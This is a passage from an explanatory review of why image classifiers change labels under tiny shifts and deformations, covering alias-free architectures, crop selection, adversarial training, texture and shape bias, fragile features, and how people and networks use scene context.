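Real shifts bring in a new strip of the scene, which the proof doesn't cover. Shifman and Weiss found that the worst one-pixel crop shift changed the alias-free network's label for 2.7% of photographs, compared with 10.2% for ConvNeXt-T, an ordinary network of the same family. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figure for the alias-free network rose to 12.3%. Its internal representation was less stable than its label. About 10% of the time, some one-pixel shift changed which other photograph had the most similar representation. So removing aliasing helps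 a good deal with real shifts, even without a guarantee, but the alias-free network was less accurate on the same photographs (74.9% against 78.3%).

*Alias-Free ViT* extends the approach to a transformer. Standard attention compares every patch with every other and passes the results through a nonlinear function, which breaks the invariance. The new model instead compares whole feature maps, multiplying two maps position by position and adding up the products. If both maps move together, the total stays the same. The model also drops the position markers, which a separate test suggested slightly improves accuracy.

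The table compares three versions of the XCiT-Small transformer on ImageNet with cyclic shifts. The worst-case column covers shifts of up to three pixels in half-pixel steps, which gives 169 positions per image.

| Version | Accuracy | Label kept, whole-pixel shift | Label kept, half-pixel shift | Worst-case accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
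| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version lost almost no accuracy, and it had the highest worst-case accuracy of the six models tested on realistic crop shifts of up to six pixels. However, it took seven times as long to train, mainly because current graphics processors handle the filtering inefficiently. Its invariance is only approximate because it uses the ordinary ReLU-like activation function, since a polynomial one lowered accuracy considerably.

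### Training on the worst of ten

Architectural repairs for shifts don't specifically address rotations. Engstrom and colleagues tried to make ResNet-50 more robust to both through training. In one version, they rotated and shifted each training picture at random, within the range used in the test. In a second version, they tried ten random settings of rotation and shift for each picture and trained on the one that caused the largest loss. They also tested voting, in which the network classifies several slightly rotated and shifted copies of the test picture and returns the most common label. The worst-case columns use the same grid of 775 settings as before.

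| Training | Accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Accuracy with voting | Worst-case accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 31.4% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 32.9% | 72.4% | 44.5% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 52.8% | 74.9% | 56.5% |

Training on random changes barely improved worst-case accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised worst-case accuracy by more than 20 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. This is probably because most images have only a few harmful settings. A single random draw usually misses them, so much of the training uses settings that the network already classifies correctly. The worst of ten draws is much more likely to be a setting that causes an error.

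This training takes about six times as long, because the program runs the network ten times for each picture before it adjusts the weights. More draws might help further but would take even longer. Even the best combination leaves an 18-point gap between ordinary and worst-case accuracy.

Random changes alone did much better on easier datasets, raising worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST and from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. The best combination of worst-of-ten training and voting reached 98.5% on MNIST and 81.5% on CIFAR-10. A method that nearly solves the problem for handwritten digits may therefore do little for photographs.

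Voting can reduce accuracy if the network hasn't trained on rotated pictures. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.6% to 80.4% with voting. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes this as a general risk of averaging over transformations, since some transformed copies may look unlike anything in the training data. It proposes undoing the transformation instead.

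Surprisingly, Alaifari and colleagues found that on MNIST, training on pixel attacks protected networks against ADef, which moves each pixel separately, better than training on ADef's own images did. After training on ADef's deformations, two networks still changed their label for 54.2% and 45.1% of ADef's attacks, compared with 6.7% and 20.3% after training on pixel attacks. Pixel attacks still succeeded every time against the networks trained on ADef.

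One possible reason is that ADef stops almost as soon as the label changes, so its images only just cause an error, while the pixel attack keeps increasing the loss within a generous limit. ADef's search getting stuck may also explain part of the pixel-trained networks' advantage. Alaifari's group cautions that the comparison needs repeating on ImageNet. Pixel training isn't a general remedy for geometric changes, since it made networks more vulnerable to shifts of up to three pixels on MNIST.

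### Always classifying the same crop

Shifman and Weiss change the network's input rather than the network itself. Their method scores every possible crop of an image and classifies only the highest-scoring one. When the camera moves by a pixel, nearly all the crops from the old image also exist in the new one. If the same crop scores highest again, the network receives exactly the same pixels and therefore outputs the same label.

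The guarantee comes from counting crops. A 224-pixel picture contains 85 × 85 crops that are 140 pixels wide. Together, the picture and all its one-pixel shifts contain 87 × 87 = 7,569 different crops, of which 83 × 83 = 6,889 appear in every version. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that all the versions share it is 6,889 / 7,569, or 91%. For pictures n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the general formula is

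((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

The scoring function must use only the pixels within the crop and apply the same rule everywhere in the picture. It doesn't need to recognise objects. Shifman and Weiss tried one function that multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers and another that detects large blobs, and the two worked about equally well.

For DINOv2, the share of photographs that kept their label under every one-pixel shift rose from 93.5% to 98.7% with the random pattern and to 98.8% with the blob detector. Both figures exceed the guaranteed 91% because two different crops of a golf ball usually get the same label anyway. Accuracy on the 1,000 test photographs fell from 84.1% to 82.7% and 82.4% respectively, a loss of about 15 photographs in each case.

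Other networks lost more accuracy, including ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, which lost 4.5 to 5.4 points. A 140-pixel crop covers only 39% of the picture's area, so it discards much of the scene and sometimes part of the object. Larger crops keep more information but weaken the guarantee, which the formula puts at only 78% for 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel picture.

The guarantee also weakens quickly for larger shifts, falling to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels. In practice, though, DINOv2 kept its label for about 90% of photographs over that range with crop selection, compared with 84% without it. The method handles only whole-pixel shifts so far, but Shifman and Weiss suggest that enlarging the picture before choosing a crop could extend it to fractions of a pixel.

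### Straightening the picture first

Crop selection is a simple form of canonicalisation, which means converting each input to a standard version before classifying it. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do this for larger changes, such as rotation, scaling and shear. These methods must determine what the standard version should look like, whereas crop selection only has to make the same choice each time.

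In *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025) train an add-on to estimate how a picture should be rotated, resized or otherwise corrected. It predicts each kind of correction separately and within fixed limits, because earlier systems of this type sometimes learned useless ones, such as squashing the picture into a line. The add-on shares its first layers with the classifier and increases the number of trainable weights by only about 2%.

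They tested the add-on with a transformer trained to classify upright handwritten digits, keeping its weights frozen. Without the add-on, the transformer classified 98.9% of upright digits correctly but only 53.0% of rotated ones. The add-on raised accuracy on rotated digits to 96.1% but lowered accuracy on upright digits by about two percentage points. Wrong corrections affected the digit 2 most, but even there the add-on fixed 4,510 of 4,991 errors and turned 372 of 4,297 correct answers into errors.

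The gains were smaller over a classifier trained on transformed pictures. On rotated, resized and sheared photographs of European moths, an ordinary classifier reached 90.2%, one trained on transformed pictures reached 95.1%, and versions with the add-on reached 95.4% and 96.5%. Results for ordinary accuracy on 12 sets of medical images were mixed. For breast ultrasound, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 82.2% and 84.7% with the add-on. That set has only 546 training images, and turning an ultrasound image can remove useful information, because one side shows where the signal comes from. On some medical sets, the add-on also predicted nearly the same correction for every picture, which Schmidt and colleagues describe as an open problem.

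Other methods need no new training. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) generates several versions of the input, uses two large existing models, CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion, to choose the most typical one, and passes it to the classifier. If photographer's bias is part of the problem, turning unusual pictures into typical ones makes sense. But according to the paper, an invariant answer can still be wrong, because the chosen version may be unusual for the classifier even if CLIP scores it as typical. The guarantee of invariance also doesn't cover changes that a program can't reverse, such as walking around an object to see its other side.

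*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) raises an objection that matters more for tiny changes, which is that the choice of version isn't guaranteed to be continuous. If two versions score almost equally, a barely visible change in the input can switch the choice, and the classifier then receives a very different picture. Canonicalisation can therefore replace a near tie between labels with an earlier one between versions. Crop selection has the same weakness when a new crop at the edge outscores the previous best one, but the counting argument limits how often this can happen.

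Straightening a picture that is already straight can also reduce accuracy. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how unlike the training data an input appears and transforms it only if the difference is large enough. This preserves most of the accuracy on ordinary pictures while keeping the gains on transformed ones. It also adds another threshold, so a very small change could alter how a picture near that threshold is treated.

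## What the label changes show about the features in use

A one-pixel shift moves all the dimples on a golf ball together, and the ball stays just as round. If the label changes anyway, the classifier may have ignored the dimples and the outline and relied on a cue that no person would accept as a reason to say "golf ball", but the change alone doesn't prove this.

This argument is right that the classifier responded to something people ignore, at least for deformations as faint as ADef's and stAdv's, because people can hardly see a difference. But its other claim, that the classifier relied on an implausible cue, doesn't follow. The classifier might rely on the dimples but measure them badly, just as a bathroom scale measures weight but may give a different reading when you move your feet.

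Several well-known experiments show that networks use different cues from people, or weight the same cues differently. But their main tests didn't involve small deformations, so they don't show that these differences cause the label changes.

### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture suggest different categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the test classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 new images, including a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of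 the 16 categories.

Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, counting only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" compared how people and networks label images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks' answers did so 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16) of the time. For example, ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant".

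The preference for texture comes more from the training photographs than from the network's design. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%.

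Training on both sets also made ResNet-50 more accurate on 13 of 15 kinds of damaged image, including elastic distortion. This is some evidence that heavy reliance on texture makes a network more vulnerable to deformations. But accuracy also improved on images with noise, fog and JPEG compression, so the network may simply have benefited from more varied training pictures.

Texture is a plausible cue. People named almost all the pure texture pictures correctly, so they evidently accept elephant skin as evidence of an elephant, but they give it less weight than the outline when the two disagree.

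### Problems with the shape score, and newer models

Researchers have since found several problems with these images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model has the same shape bias whether it gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right or 80% and 20%. When the team allowed convolutional networks to give any of their usual labels, the answer matched the shape on only 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. It matched neither on about three-quarters of them, and the score ignores all of those answers.

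People had trouble with the images too. In a test with 88 participants, agreement about the textures was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues built a replacement set of 6,000 images with cleaner shapes and textures, which raised that agreement to 0.80. Convolutional networks recognised 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes in this set, so they could use shape as well, although they still did better with texture.

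The shape score also depends on the background. In the original images, the borrowed texture covers the whole picture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, a 2025 paper, describes a version that keeps the texture on the object but removes it from the background. This raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on stylised pictures did, although the networks hadn't changed.

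Some newer models are closer to people in how much they rely on shape. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, measured a shape bias of 60% for a large version of OpenCLIP. Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted for classification, had reached 99%. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. This may explain its high score, which some had attributed to its training as a generator. When Wolff and colleagues blurred OpenCLIP's input pictures, its shape bias rose steadily with the amount of blur, without any retraining. The model had evidently learned to use shape, but relied on fine texture when it was available.

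Training with language may also help. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image networks trained with language guidance relied less on texture and more on shape than standard networks did. The test used TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, so the effect may differ for full-sized pictures.

Shape bias doesn't show whether a model and a person fail on the same pictures. Error consistency measures this by comparing how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance:

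κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here, agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a model are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

A moderate blur raised OpenCLIP's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, which halved the gap to the agreement between two people. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models on heavily distorted pictures, reported values between 0.15 and 0.45 for different models. So even highly accurate models often make errors on different pictures than people do. This fits the idea that models and people weight cues differently, but it doesn't identify the cues.

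### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't use an object's overall shape at all. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which each final feature depends on a patch of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The network gives every patch a score for each label, then averages the scores:

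score for a label = average of that label's scores over all patches.

The average doesn't depend on where the patches are. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore give more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a whole bicycle.

Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on normal and stylised photographs. The table shows how often each network's five highest-scoring labels included the correct one.

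| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary photographs | Trained and tested on stylised photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A classifier can therefore label ordinary ImageNet photographs fairly accurately from local detail, without using how the parts fit together. Once repainting has removed that detail, small patches are nearly useless for classification.

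BagNets add up the scores of individual image patches, so it's easy to see which patches matter. Some of the cues were sensible, such as a flamingo's beak, but others weren't. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the photograph. They identified book jackets mainly by the printed text, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites.

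Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks work this way, since the BagNet results show only that a network can. They scrambled pictures in a way that kept the local textures but destroyed the overall shapes. People found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered patches of a picture one at a time and then together. If a network just adds up local evidence, the separate effects should add up to the joint effect. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which evidently combine information over longer distances.

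BagNets also show that implausible cues don't necessarily cause instability. When a picture of a tench moves by one pixel, the fingers holding the fish move with it. A BagNet that scored a patch at every position could therefore rely entirely on fingers and still be almost perfectly stable under shifts. So a classifier's stability isn't a good test of whether it uses implausible cues.

### Predictive but fragile features

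The most direct evidence that adversarial changes act on useful cues comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature f as any rule that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is zero and its variance is 1. With two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0,

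and robustly useful if this still holds after someone has made the most damaging allowed change δ to every image:

average of the smallest y × f(x + δ) > 0.

Suppose cats are labeled +1 and dogs −1, and a feature averages 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs. Its usefulness is 0.3. If a tiny change to the pixels can move the feature by 0.5 in either direction, its worst-case usefulness is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The feature helps on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong animal. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between this feature and one that is equally useful but robust.

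To find out whether networks really learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that look mislabelled:

1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog.
2. Change its pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat". To a person, it still looks like a dog.
3. Store it under the label "cat".
4. Do the same for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

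If the pixel changes were meaningless quirks of one classifier, the new network should learn nothing useful about real cats. In one version of the experiment, each picture's new label was random, while in another, every label had a fixed replacement, so that all the dog pictures might be labelled "cat". The second version is a harder test, because a network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would then call real dogs "cats".

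| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet with broader labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed replacement labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network trained almost entirely on apparently mislabelled pictures classified 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The small pixel changes in the training pictures must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the newly assigned categories.

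This is strong evidence that predictive but fragile features exist and that networks use them, but it doesn't show that every adversarial example depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. Gabriel Goh found that the altered pictures with random labels contain a little robust information about the new label, which explains a small part of the 63.3%. That can't explain the 43.7%, because with fixed replacement labels the robust features point to the wrong answer.

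*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are as useful as natural ones. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. This is a stricter requirement than helping one classifier with one set of labels.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small, highly predictive parts of sensible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, though others may be patterns that no person would recognise. A person might also use whiskers to identify a cat, but wouldn't change their mind because a few had become slightly fainter.

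All of this concerns changes in pixel values. Sub-pixel deformations are similar enough to these changes that they can probably alter the label through some of the same features, but perhaps not all.

### How a label can change without an odd cue

Aliasing can change a label even when the network uses a sensible cue, such as dimples, because its measurement of the cue depends on where the cue falls on the sampling grid.

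When a classifier's top two scores are close, a small disturbance of any cue can change the label. Suppose "golf ball" gets 3.0 points from the dimples, 1.5 from the round outline and 0.5 from the grass, for a total of 5.0, while "ping-pong ball" has 4.9. If a shift reduces the dimples' contribution by just 5%, to 2.85, "golf ball" falls to 4.85 and the label changes, even though the dimples are still by far the most important cue. Real networks don't add up named cues so neatly, but near ties can have the same effect in them.

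Results for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B fit this explanation. Wani and colleagues asked the model an open-ended question about a picture and about a shifted copy, then compared its internal states just before it answered. The states had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Yet shifts changed about 6% of the model's multiple-choice answers. Rotations turned 390 right answers into wrong ones and 262 wrong answers into right ones. One would expect far fewer corrections if rotation mainly destroyed odd cues that had led to right answers. The corrections don't rule out such cues, since the cues could also have caused some of the original mistakes.

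Petrini and colleagues provide a different kind of counterevidence. For a network with output f, their ratio between the effects of smooth deformation and equally large noise is

R = typical ‖f(deformed x) − f(x)‖² / typical ‖f(x + noise) − f(x)‖².

R tracked the error rates of their 15 CIFAR-10 networks very closely, with a correlation of 0.97 on a logarithmic scale. The relationship was roughly

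error rate ≈ 0.2 × √R.

An R of 1 corresponds to an error rate of about 20%, and an R of 0.01 to about 2%. The most accurate networks are therefore relatively insensitive to deformation. One would expect the opposite if accuracy depended mainly on cues that small deformations destroy.

But a network with a low ratio R isn't necessarily stable, because R can also fall when the noise in the denominator has a larger effect. With more training images, networks became more sensitive to noise, while their sensitivity to deformation rose in some cases and fell in others. Stability to deformation alone predicted accuracy much less well than R did. Petrini and colleagues suggest that good classifiers need outputs that change steeply near the boundaries between labels, which makes them more sensitive overall, but that they learn to be less sensitive in the directions of smooth deformations.

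The ratio also can't distinguish shape from texture. A smooth deformation moves neighbouring pixels by almost the same amount, so a patch of fur stays nearly intact, and a network that relied only on fur could have a low R. Because the deformations were random, the result doesn't rule out the rare harmful ones that ADef finds.

### People are swayed too

The argument from label changes assumes that the altered picture makes no difference to people. For pixel changes, this isn't quite true.

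In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues calculated pixel changes that fooled ten convolutional networks at once. Some of these networks had an extra layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. The researchers showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut visual processing short. The participants had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

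In one condition, people chose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, they might see a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered so that networks would call it a dog. More often than chance, people picked the label that the alteration was designed to produce. This is good evidence that the alteration steered their answers, since lower image quality alone would have made them guess evenly. When the correct label was available, 29 of 35 people made more mistakes on altered pictures of cats and dogs than on unaltered ones. As a control, the researchers also added the same pattern upside down, and 22 of the 35 did worse with the pattern the right way up than with it upside down.

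These changes were large enough to see, at 32/255, and people with unlimited time generally still named the right object. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used much smaller changes and no time limit. They showed people two nearly identical versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if both showed an omelette. With changes of 2/255, people had a small but statistically reliable tendency to choose the version that the networks would choose, doing so 52% of the time. A network that the researchers hadn't used to calculate the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time.

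People were also more likely to choose changes calculated on a transformer than on a convolutional network. The transformer had a higher shape bias (46.9% against 41.7%), and its changes followed the picture's edges more closely. The arrows for ADef and stAdv also gather at edges, so deformations might slightly influence people's choices too, but Veerabadran and colleagues tested only changes in pixel values.

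*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested whether people can guess a network's labels. Participants saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When offered the network's label and a random alternative, they chose the network's label 74% of the time. When they had to choose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants matched the network more often than chance.

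Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results and found that the 88% figure makes the agreement look much stronger than it was, because someone who matched the network on just two of the 48 images counted as above chance. Average agreement was only about 10%, compared with 2% by chance. This agreement came largely from a few images that resembled the object the network named, such as a chain-link fence.

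Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the test with ten of the images and four labels per image. When the other three labels were chosen at random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When those labels shared obvious features with the image, such as an orange curve that could belong to a volcano or a table lamp, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. People seem to have guessed sensibly from colour and rough shape, whereas the network chose one of 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence.

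People and networks share some sensitivities, so the patterns in adversarial images are sometimes partly meaningful to people. But the overlap is small. A person may find one image of an omelette slightly more cat-like than another without thinking that either shows a cat.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions, and more than one can be right for the same classifier.

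| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Aliasing | Most label changes disappear when the network samples properly, even with the same training photographs |
| Near ties | Labels change mainly when the top two scores were close, whatever cues produced them |
| Heavy reliance on texture | Training on stylised pictures makes labels more stable, and new labels tend to match the object's surface |
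| Predictive but fragile features | A network trained on deformed and relabelled pictures does well on ordinary ones |

There is fairly good evidence that aliasing causes many of the label changes under tiny shifts. In Shifman and Weiss's test of the worst one-pixel shift, about three-quarters of the label changes disappeared when an alias-free network replaced an ordinary one from the same family. The alias-free network was a little less accurate, so it may not use exactly the same cues, but there's no obvious reason for it to have stopped using implausible ones. The remaining quarter of the label changes needs another explanation.

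Zhang's blur changed only how ResNet-50 samples, and the stylised pictures of Geirhos and colleagues changed only its training data. To separate the effects of aliasing and texture, a researcher could train networks with each change alone, with both and with neither, then shift the same test pictures and count the label changes. Comparing only pictures with similar gaps between the top two scores would show how much of any difference came from near ties. Blurring the input would be a worse test because it removes both fine texture and the rapid variation that causes aliasing.

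ADef may change labels for a different reason than one-pixel shifts do, because it chooses a separate movement for every pixel. It succeeded less often when the movements had to be smoother, which would fit with it mainly disrupting fine texture. But requiring smoothness also gives the search fewer options, which would lower its success rate anyway. Running ADef on an alias-free network and on one trained on stylised pictures would help to distinguish these possibilities.

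The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues would also work with deformations. A researcher could use stAdv to deform each CIFAR-10 dog image until a classifier calls it a cat, label it a cat, and train a new network on the results. If that network recognised cats in unaltered images far more often than chance, the deformations must have created patterns that real cat images share. If it did no better than chance, the label changes would look more like errors specific to the original classifier.

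## What the scene tells a classifier, and how much models depend on it

The photograph shows the golf ball's dimples and round outline, but also the grass around it. Grass helps a classifier recognize golf balls in ordinary photographs, as it does with cows, but misleads it when the object is somewhere else. Psychologists have studied how people deal with the same trade-off since the 1970s.

### How people use the scene

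In 1975, the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed people a scene, such as a kitchen, and then briefly showed them a drawing of an object to identify. According to a summary for students (ShortCutsTV, 2017), some objects belonged in the scene and others didn't, such as a drum, or a mailbox that looked like a loaf of bread. Sometimes there was no scene. People identified the most objects after a fitting scene, fewer after no scene, and the fewest after a scene that didn't fit.

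Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, divided "fitting" into five relations. An object should rest on something, hide what is behind it, be likely in that kind of scene, be in a likely position there, and be the right size compared with its neighbours. They drew 42 objects on clear sheets and laid them over 17 backgrounds, so they could put a fire hydrant in a kitchen or on top of a mailbox. Each of 96 students read an object's name, saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, and then saw a dot marking one position. The student had to say whether the named object had been there.

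Students missed 24.9% of objects in normal positions and 45.0% of objects that broke at least one relation. They also made slightly more false alarms in the second case, so the extra misses weren't simply due to saying "no" more often when something looked odd. Biederman's group calculated d′, which measures how well people tell two cases apart, regardless of how readily they say yes. It fell from 1.62 for normal objects to 0.54 for objects that broke three relations, where zero would mean that they couldn't tell at all. Detection suffered as much for a hydrant on a mailbox as for a hydrant in a kitchen, so people were using more than a list of things found in a street. Normal objects in the same picture as an odd one were as easy to detect as usual.

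The early experiments had a mixed reception. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* reports that critics thought they hadn't dealt properly with response bias, and *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) mentions failed attempts to replicate the effect. Later researchers mostly asked people to name objects instead. In a 2004 experiment by Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter, people saw a colour scene for 80 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then named what they had seen. *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* lists several studies in which people recognised objects faster and more accurately when the objects matched their backgrounds.

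Asking people to name the object doesn't rule out guessing either. Someone who glimpses a small white blob on a fairway may say "golf ball" without having seen any dimples. Such guessing is a serious problem for a theory of perception, but it matters less when comparing people with classifiers, whose scores also mix evidence from the object and the scene.

### How much weight the scene deserves

Probability theory gives a rough standard. For two labels A and B,

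odds of A over B = (odds given the scene alone) × (how much better A explains the object's appearance than B does).

Suppose that in a kitchen, a toaster is 1,000 times as likely as a fire hydrant. If the object is large and sharp, its appearance might be 100,000 times as likely for a hydrant as for a toaster, which makes a hydrant 100 times as likely overall. If the object is a small red blur, its appearance might be only 10 times as likely for a hydrant, which makes a toaster 100 times as likely overall. The formula assumes that the object would look the same in any scene, which isn't quite true, since lighting and viewing angle vary between scenes. But it implies that the scene should matter a lot for small or unclear objects and very little for large, clear ones.

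It also shows that some mistakes are reasonable. A system that follows this rule perfectly will sometimes call a blurry hydrant in a kitchen a toaster, but over many ordinary photographs it will be right more often than a system that ignores the scene. So an error on a misplaced object isn't enough to show that a model relies too heavily on context, because that also depends on how clearly the object was visible.

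### People and networks on the same pictures

In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) varied the size of the object as well as its surroundings. They used 2,259 photographs of everyday scenes, with 55 kinds of target object, and ran ten experiments with 80 online participants each. A box first marked where the object would be. In most of the experiments, the picture then appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant typed one word.

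When people saw only a tight crop around the object, they named 14.0% of the smallest objects and 67.0% of the largest. Adding the whole scene raised accuracy to roughly 66% for the smallest objects (4.7 times as high) and 74% for the largest (1.1 times as high). This is close to what following the probability rule would produce.

Other experiments tested what people need from the scene:

- Blurring the surroundings made no detectable difference until the blur was quite strong. The same blur usually did more harm on the object itself, although it affected far fewer pixels.
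- Cutting the picture into four pieces and shuffling them made no difference as long as the object's own piece stayed in place. With 16 or 64 pieces, accuracy fell.
- Replacing the surroundings with a texture that kept the colours and fine patterns, but contained nothing recognisable, didn't help and slightly reduced accuracy.
- Showing the scene alone for just 25 milliseconds before the object was enough to help.

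*The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition* reports a similar result for textures. People named objects that suited a real scene more accurately than objects that didn't, but the difference wasn't reliable when the background was a texture made from the scene. People seem to use a coarse impression of what is where, and colour and pattern alone aren't enough.

People did worse when Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into unsuitable scenes than when they saw only the tight crop. Palmer had also found that people did worse with an unsuitable scene than with no scene.

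The group also built a network called CATNet, which processes the whole picture and an enlarged view of the object separately and then combines them over several steps. They trained it only on ordinary photographs. Like people, CATNet was more accurate with context and less accurate when the context was unsuitable, and a full scene helped it most with small objects. But context multiplied its accuracy on the smallest objects by 2.5, compared with 4.7 for people. Two established systems, DeepLab and YOLO3, gained less from context than CATNet did. All three did worse than people on small objects, even though the models chose from 55 labels while people could type any word.

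These networks therefore used context too little where it would have helped most. This may be partly because they had trouble with small objects in general, as Zhang's group suggests for DeepLab and YOLO3. The networks are also old now. But most ImageNet photographs show a large object in the middle, and there relying on context too much is the more common problem.

### ImageNet-9: the same object on another background

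Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, took ImageNet photographs from nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and separated each object from its background. (This is Kai Xiao, not the Xiao who developed stAdv.) ImageNet includes rectangles drawn around many objects, and the group removed an object by covering its rectangle with a strip of the surrounding scene. To cut out an object, they used a program that traces its outline. They could then paste each object onto another photograph's background.

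Networks trained on nothing but backgrounds classified 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 11%. So backgrounds contain a lot of information about the label, but this doesn't show how much an ordinary network uses it. To measure that, the group defined a background gap:

background gap = accuracy with a background from the same category − accuracy with a background from a random category.

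Both versions in the formula have rough outlines and pasted edges, so the errors these cause largely cancel. Comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs would be simpler, but it would also count those errors.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original photographs | Same-category background | Random background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
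| The nine categories only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

For the network trained on all of ImageNet, pasting the object onto another background from the same category lowered accuracy by 14 points, more than twice the further drop from switching to a random background. Without this same-category control, most of the accuracy lost to cutting and pasting would have looked like dependence on context.

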